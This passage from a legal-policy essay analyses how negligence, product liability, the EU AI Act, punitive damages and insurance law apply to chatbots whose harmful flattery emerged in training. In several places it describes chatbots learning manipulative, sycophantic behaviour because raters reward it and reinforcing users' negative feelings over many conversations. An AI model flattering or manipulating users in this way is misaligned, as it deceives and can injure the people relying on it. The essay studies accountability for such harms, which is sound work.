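Someone harmed by a chatbot can often win compensation without showing that anyone at the company intended the harm. Intent matters more for punishment, because it can expose the company to punitive damages and some criminal charges. The company can also lose its insurance coverage if it intended the harm.

### Claims that do not depend on intent

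In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A user who sued the hypothetical chatbot company would not need the memo to show a lack of reasonable care if a careful developer would have tested long conversations. Ayres and Balkin would apply a similar standard of care to AI programs generally.

Strict product liability requires even less, because the seller of a defective product must pay even if it was careful. In California, a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective by showing that its risks outweigh its benefits, or that it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Knowledge matters more in claims about a missing warning, because a company has to warn only about risks it knew of or experts could have known of at the time.

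Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. Hilbert notes that most have looked for defects in individual features, but that at least one, in the case against Character Technologies, treated an entire chatbot as a product.

AB 316, the California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. So the chatbot company could not blame the model for what it told a user in February, but the company could argue that nobody had been able to foresee the harm. That argument would be much weaker for a conversation in April, after the memo.

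AB 316 closes only part of the responsibility gap that Matthias described. A negligence claim can still fail if the harm was unforeseeable, and the law does not treat the developer as having intended what the model did.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The damage can be psychological if it is medically recognized. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm the behavior causes.

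Under the directive, a developer has a defense if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. The defense applies to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers could lose it once the behavior becomes discoverable. The directive can therefore make a company pay for leaving a behavior in place without any finding that the company intended it.

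### The EU ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective" or the "effect" of seriously distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

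The word "effect" means that regulators do not have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behavior. But the word "purposefully" lets developers argue that nobody intended the flattery that emerged in training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines reject a narrow reading. They recognize that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques earn high scores from the people who rate its answers.

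Krook doubts that the ban will stop the harm chatbots are most likely to do. A chatbot can reinforce someone's negative feelings over months of conversations that each seem insignificant, so it may be hard to identify the decision it distorted. Krook also thinks the Act relies too much on telling users they are talking to a machine, since there is some evidence that such labels make people trust it more.

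### Punitive damages, crimes and insurance

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines malice as either acting with intent to cause injury or despicable conduct with a willful and knowing disregard for other people's rights or safety. A person acts with knowing disregard when they are aware of the probable dangerous consequences of their conduct and deliberately fail to avoid them.

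Intent to injure is therefore enough for punitive damages but not necessary. The second definition is close to recklessness, and the Raine family's lawyers rely on it when they accuse OpenAI of conscious disregard. A company that keeps a flattering chatbot to retain users, knowing that the chatbot will probably injure some of them, could owe punitive damages even if it regrets the injuries.

When US jurors set punitive damages, they may consider harm to thousands of other users in deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was, but under the Constitution they may not punish the company directly for that harm. Punitive awards of ten or more times the plaintiff's compensation are also rarely constitutional.

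Intent can also decide whether a company has committed a crime, as with federal hacking offenses that require intentional access. But Diamantis points out that many of the most common corporate crimes, including money laundering and several kinds of fraud, require only knowledge. For these crimes, the dispute over whether a company can know what no single employee knows may matter more than the one over whether knowing amounts to intending.

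A company can also lose its insurance. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code says that an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's willful act, though it remains liable for one caused by negligence. California also does not allow insurers to cover punitive damages. Suppose a jury awards an injured user of the chatbot $2 million in compensation and, if it finds malice, another $6 million in punitive damages. If the company has enough insurance and no deductible, the bill might look like this:

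| What the jury finds | Insurer pays | Company pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | $2 million | Nothing |
| Conscious disregard of safety | $2 million | $6 million |
| Intent to injure | Nothing | $8 million |

The conclusion in the middle row is less certain than it looks. In a 1993 pollution case, a California appeals court held that a willful act includes one done with knowledge that damage is highly probable or substantially certain. The chatbot company in the earlier example should expect about two serious injuries a month. It can be almost sure of at least one over a year, and its insurer might refuse to pay on that basis. The company could reply that it never knew who would be hurt, and that by the insurer's reasoning almost any business with enough customers would lose its coverage.

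Losing the insurance punishes the company, but it can also hurt the victim. A large developer can pay $8 million itself, while a small one might go bankrupt and pay almost nothing. A plaintiff may therefore have a reason to allege negligence even with some evidence of intent.

### Whose state of mind counts under section 3294

Respondeat superior can make a company pay compensation for any employee's wrong, but section 3294 allows punitive damages against the company only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, authorized the malicious conduct, or knew about it and approved it afterward. A managing agent is an employee with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine company policy.

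A plaintiff would do better to treat the chatbot company's decision to go ahead with the June release as the malicious conduct than to argue that the company approved malicious conduct after the event. Keeping a behavior after learning of it resembles such approval, but there must first be malicious conduct to approve, and nobody at the company acted maliciously in February, when no one had connected the facts.

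The tester, the engineer and the support analyst are probably not managing agents, so combining what they know would not be enough. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that advised the chemical company Dow on appeal, describes a similar problem in *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (2018). In a groundwater contamination case, a jury awarded the city of Modesto $75 million in punitive damages against Dow. The city relied on Dow's "product stewards", who had to understand the dangers of its chemicals and helped write instructions for customers. The trial judge reduced the award to about $5.4 million, and the appeals court removed it entirely because the stewards lacked ultimate authority over what Dow told its customers. The court did not publish that part of its opinion as precedent, but the people who test AI models could easily be in the same position.

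An earlier case, *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), was more favorable to plaintiffs. The California Court of Appeal upheld punitive damages over the 1978 Ford Bronco, whose roof collapsed when the vehicle rolled over with a family inside. Ford's safety engineers had concluded that unreinforced fiberglass should never enclose passengers, but Ford used it for part of the roof. It also dropped a planned roll bar and skipped its usual testing to bring the vehicle to market sooner.

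Ford argued that nobody had told its top management about the risk. The judges thought it was enough that executives in the truck division would ordinarily have known the engineers' conclusions and had the power to act on them. They wrote that it was hard to imagine proving malice in a large corporation without "piecing together knowledge and acts" of its many managing agents. A plaintiff could use circumstantial evidence to show that information had reached the people who made policy. The US Supreme Court later vacated the decision on other grounds.

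*Morgan v. J-M Manufacturing* (California Court of Appeal, 2021) shows the limits of this approach. A jury had awarded punitive damages to a man exposed to asbestos in the company's pipes. His lawyers relied on *Romo* to argue that they did not need to identify a particular officer or manager because the entire organization was involved. The court reversed the award because it found no evidence that anyone responsible for company policy had the required state of mind.

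At the chatbot company, then, who read the memo matters more than who wrote it. If the head of the product read it before approving the June release, a jury could consider what that person knew. If only the testing team saw it, the company would probably owe only compensation, even though some of its employees understood the danger.

### The K.G.M. verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube, and also found malice, oppression or fraud in the design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury added another $3 million to punish the companies,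 of which Meta owes $2.1 million and Google the rest.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media*, the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which executives discussed their products' addictive effects on children. They also presented evidence that the companies had deliberately designed the products to hook young users.

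The verdict does not establish that anyone wanted to hurt her. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* asked only whether each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and the jury answered yes without specifying which of the three or naming a responsible person. When Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June, she wrote that the evidence showed Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of its young users, as quoted in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the plaintiff's side. Her wording matches the second definition of malice, which does not require intent to injure.

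Meta and YouTube appealed the verdict in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and the appeals appear to still be pending. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but it does not bind other courts.

It is also only a partial guide to cases about emergent behavior. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which people deliberately designed, but nobody designs a chatbot's flattery in the same way. The better comparison is with what Meta learned about its products after building them. In a related federal case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that Meta employees had written internal documents indicating that its platforms were addictive. The two sides still disputed whether Meta had designed the platforms to be addictive.

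### When ignorance is cheaper

The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) describes Meta's own studies of children and teenagers, including one called Project Myst, as key evidence in K.G.M. on the claims about careless design and missing warnings. Another company might conclude that it is safer not to do such studies.

Diamantis explains that an internal audit can help a company prevent crimes, but can also give it knowledge that turns otherwise lawful conduct into a crime. If a court must find one employee who knew everything, a company can protect itself by dividing information among employees so that no one does. Adding together what employees know removes that advantage and rewards companies for managing information well. But Diamantis warns that too broad a definition of knowledge would lead companies to waste money on compliance. He notes that JPMorgan already has three times as many compliance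 officers as the FBI has agents.

A simple example shows how a penalty for knowledge can discourage testing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot has a severe flaw, which would cost it $50 million in compensation, and a 40% chance that it has a mild one, which would cost $5 million. A test that would reveal either flaw costs $1 million, and a fix costs $13 million. Suppose also that punitive damages, when a jury awards them, are twice the compensation. The developer's expected costs are:

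| | No punitive damages | Punitive damages for known flaws | Punitive damages for known flaws and for avoiding the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not test | $7 million | $7 million | $21 million |
| Tests, then does whatever is cheapest | $4.3 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

Without punitive damages, the developer runs the test, fixes a severe flaw and pays compensation for a mild one. If it owed punitive damages for any flaw it knew about, it would have to fix the mild one too. Skipping the test would then be cheaper, and a severe flaw would stay in the product. Adding a penalty for skipping the test would make testing worthwhile again, but the developer would then spend $13 million to remove a mild flaw that does $5 million of harm, the kind of waste that worries Diamantis.

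The problem is smaller if juries award punitive damages only for keeping a serious flaw. The developer in this example would then test, because finding a mild flaw would not expose it to punitive damages. Courts can therefore encourage testing by limiting when they treat keeping a known flaw as malicious.

Published test results become evidence against the developers that look hardest for problems. The Raine family's lawyers used OpenAI's later test scores to argue that its original tests of GPT-4o were inadequate, and Anthropic learned of its three break-ins only because it reviewed old transcripts. If a developer reports a 2% rate of affirmed false beliefs, a plaintiff's lawyer can show that number to the jury, but the lawyer has no such number for a competitor that never measured its rate, even if the competitor's product is worse.

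Testing can also help a developer in court, as OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors did in the Walters case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good documentation reduces the liability of responsible AI developers. It cites research on the nuclear industry, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of risk management can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. The comparison may be too optimistic for AI, because nuclear operators all work under close supervision, while an AI developer that publishes more than the law requires may give plaintiffs material that its competitors keep private or never produce.

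### Duties to test and keep records

One remedy is to require every developer to test, so that those that look for problems are no worse off than those that don't. Negligence law already does some of this. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, can influence what a court considers reasonable. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Likewise, an AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors also skip a cheap test.

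California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, creates more specific duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also give the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

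These duties would do little about the chatbot company's flattery. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two injuries a month in unrelated conversations would not qualify, however long they continued. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering such injuries. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models and to track and report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to one person's health.

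Kierans and colleagues would also have developers record how they weigh risks against benefits, and why. Such a record could help a court decide whether a company kept a behavior because of its benefits or in spite of its harm. Keeping the record would take staff time, and employees who know that a court may read their explanations will write them with that in mind. A required record can also become a form that people fill in without thinking. Kierans and colleagues describe how, before the Fukushima nuclear disaster, regulators and companies in Japan followed formal procedures but still overlooked uncomfortable facts.

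### Protection for good-faith testing

Lawmakers could instead protect developers that look for problems. In US aviation, for example, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a safety program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar rule for AI might bar plaintiffs from using a test result to win punitive damages if the developer reported the result and responded to it promptly.

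This protection would mainly disadvantage injured people, who could lose some of their best evidence. If a rule had kept Meta's studies out of court, the K.G.M. jury would have known much less about what the company understood. A company could also run embarrassing research through the protected program just to keep it from being used. Limiting the protection to punitive damages would be safer, because injured people could still see the results and use them to claim compensation.

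Capping liability would protect developers more broadly. Kierans and colleagues suggest a system modeled on a 1957 US law that limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, with certification for developers that follow good safety practices. A cap makes the cost of an accident more predictable for the company, but it doesn't reduce the harm, and the victims or the public must bear any damage above the cap.

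### Deadlines to respond to a known behavior

A company can leave a behavior in a model for months while saying it is still investigating. A deadline would make that harder. Cybersecurity researchers already use similar deadlines, telling a company about a flaw privately and giving it a limited time to fix it before they publish. SB 53 sets deadlines for reporting but not for fixing. A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

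A fixed deadline for repairs could do harm because a rushed fix may be worse than the original problem. For example, the chatbot company might remove the chatbot's flattery within 30 days but release a version that tells more people with urgent symptoms to wait. A better rule might let the company remove the behavior, limit it, or explain in writing why it is keeping it. The explanation would also be useful evidence of the company's reasons.

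The rule also has to define when a deadline starts. If it starts when the developer confirms the behavior, the developer has a reason to delay confirmation. If it starts with the first complaint, a developer with hundreds of millions of users could face thousands of deadlines at once, most for problems that turn out not to exist. A reasonable compromise would be to start it when a credible test or a set number of complaints points to the same behavior, though any number would be somewhat arbitrary.

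### A presumption where records are missing

If a developer has no record of tests that it should have run, a court could presume that it knew what those tests would have shown. The developer could then try to prove that it did not know. Under a related rule in the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. This presumption does not extend to what anyone at the company knew.

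Hilbert lists the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model as one of four gaps in current liability law, and a presumption of knowledge would make this easier for plaintiffs. It would also remove most of the benefit of staying ignorant. But it could make an honest company that lost a file look as guilty as one that destroyed it. Developers might also respond by keeping every conversation indefinitely, including private ones about people's health and relationships. Limiting the presumption to records that the law specifically requires would reduce both risks.

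In California, lawmakers would also have to decide whose knowledge a court should presume. A presumption about only the company in general would not satisfy section 3294, which requires that an officer, director or managing agent had the relevant state of mind. Even if a court presumed from a missing test report that the head of the product knew about the flattery, that would not show whether he or she kept it to retain users or because the available fix was worse.
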